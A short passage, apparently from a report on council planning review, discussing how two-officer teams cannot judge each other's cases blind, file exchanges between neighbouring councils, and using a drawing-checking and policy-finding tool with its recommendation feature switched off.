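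In a small council with a team of two, each officer will probably have heard about the other's difficult cases, so neither can judge them blind. Money alone may not solve this. Neighbouring councils could exchange sampled files, though the reviewers would have less local knowledge. If councils can't do that, the tool can still check the drawings and find the policies for officers, with its recommendation switched off.
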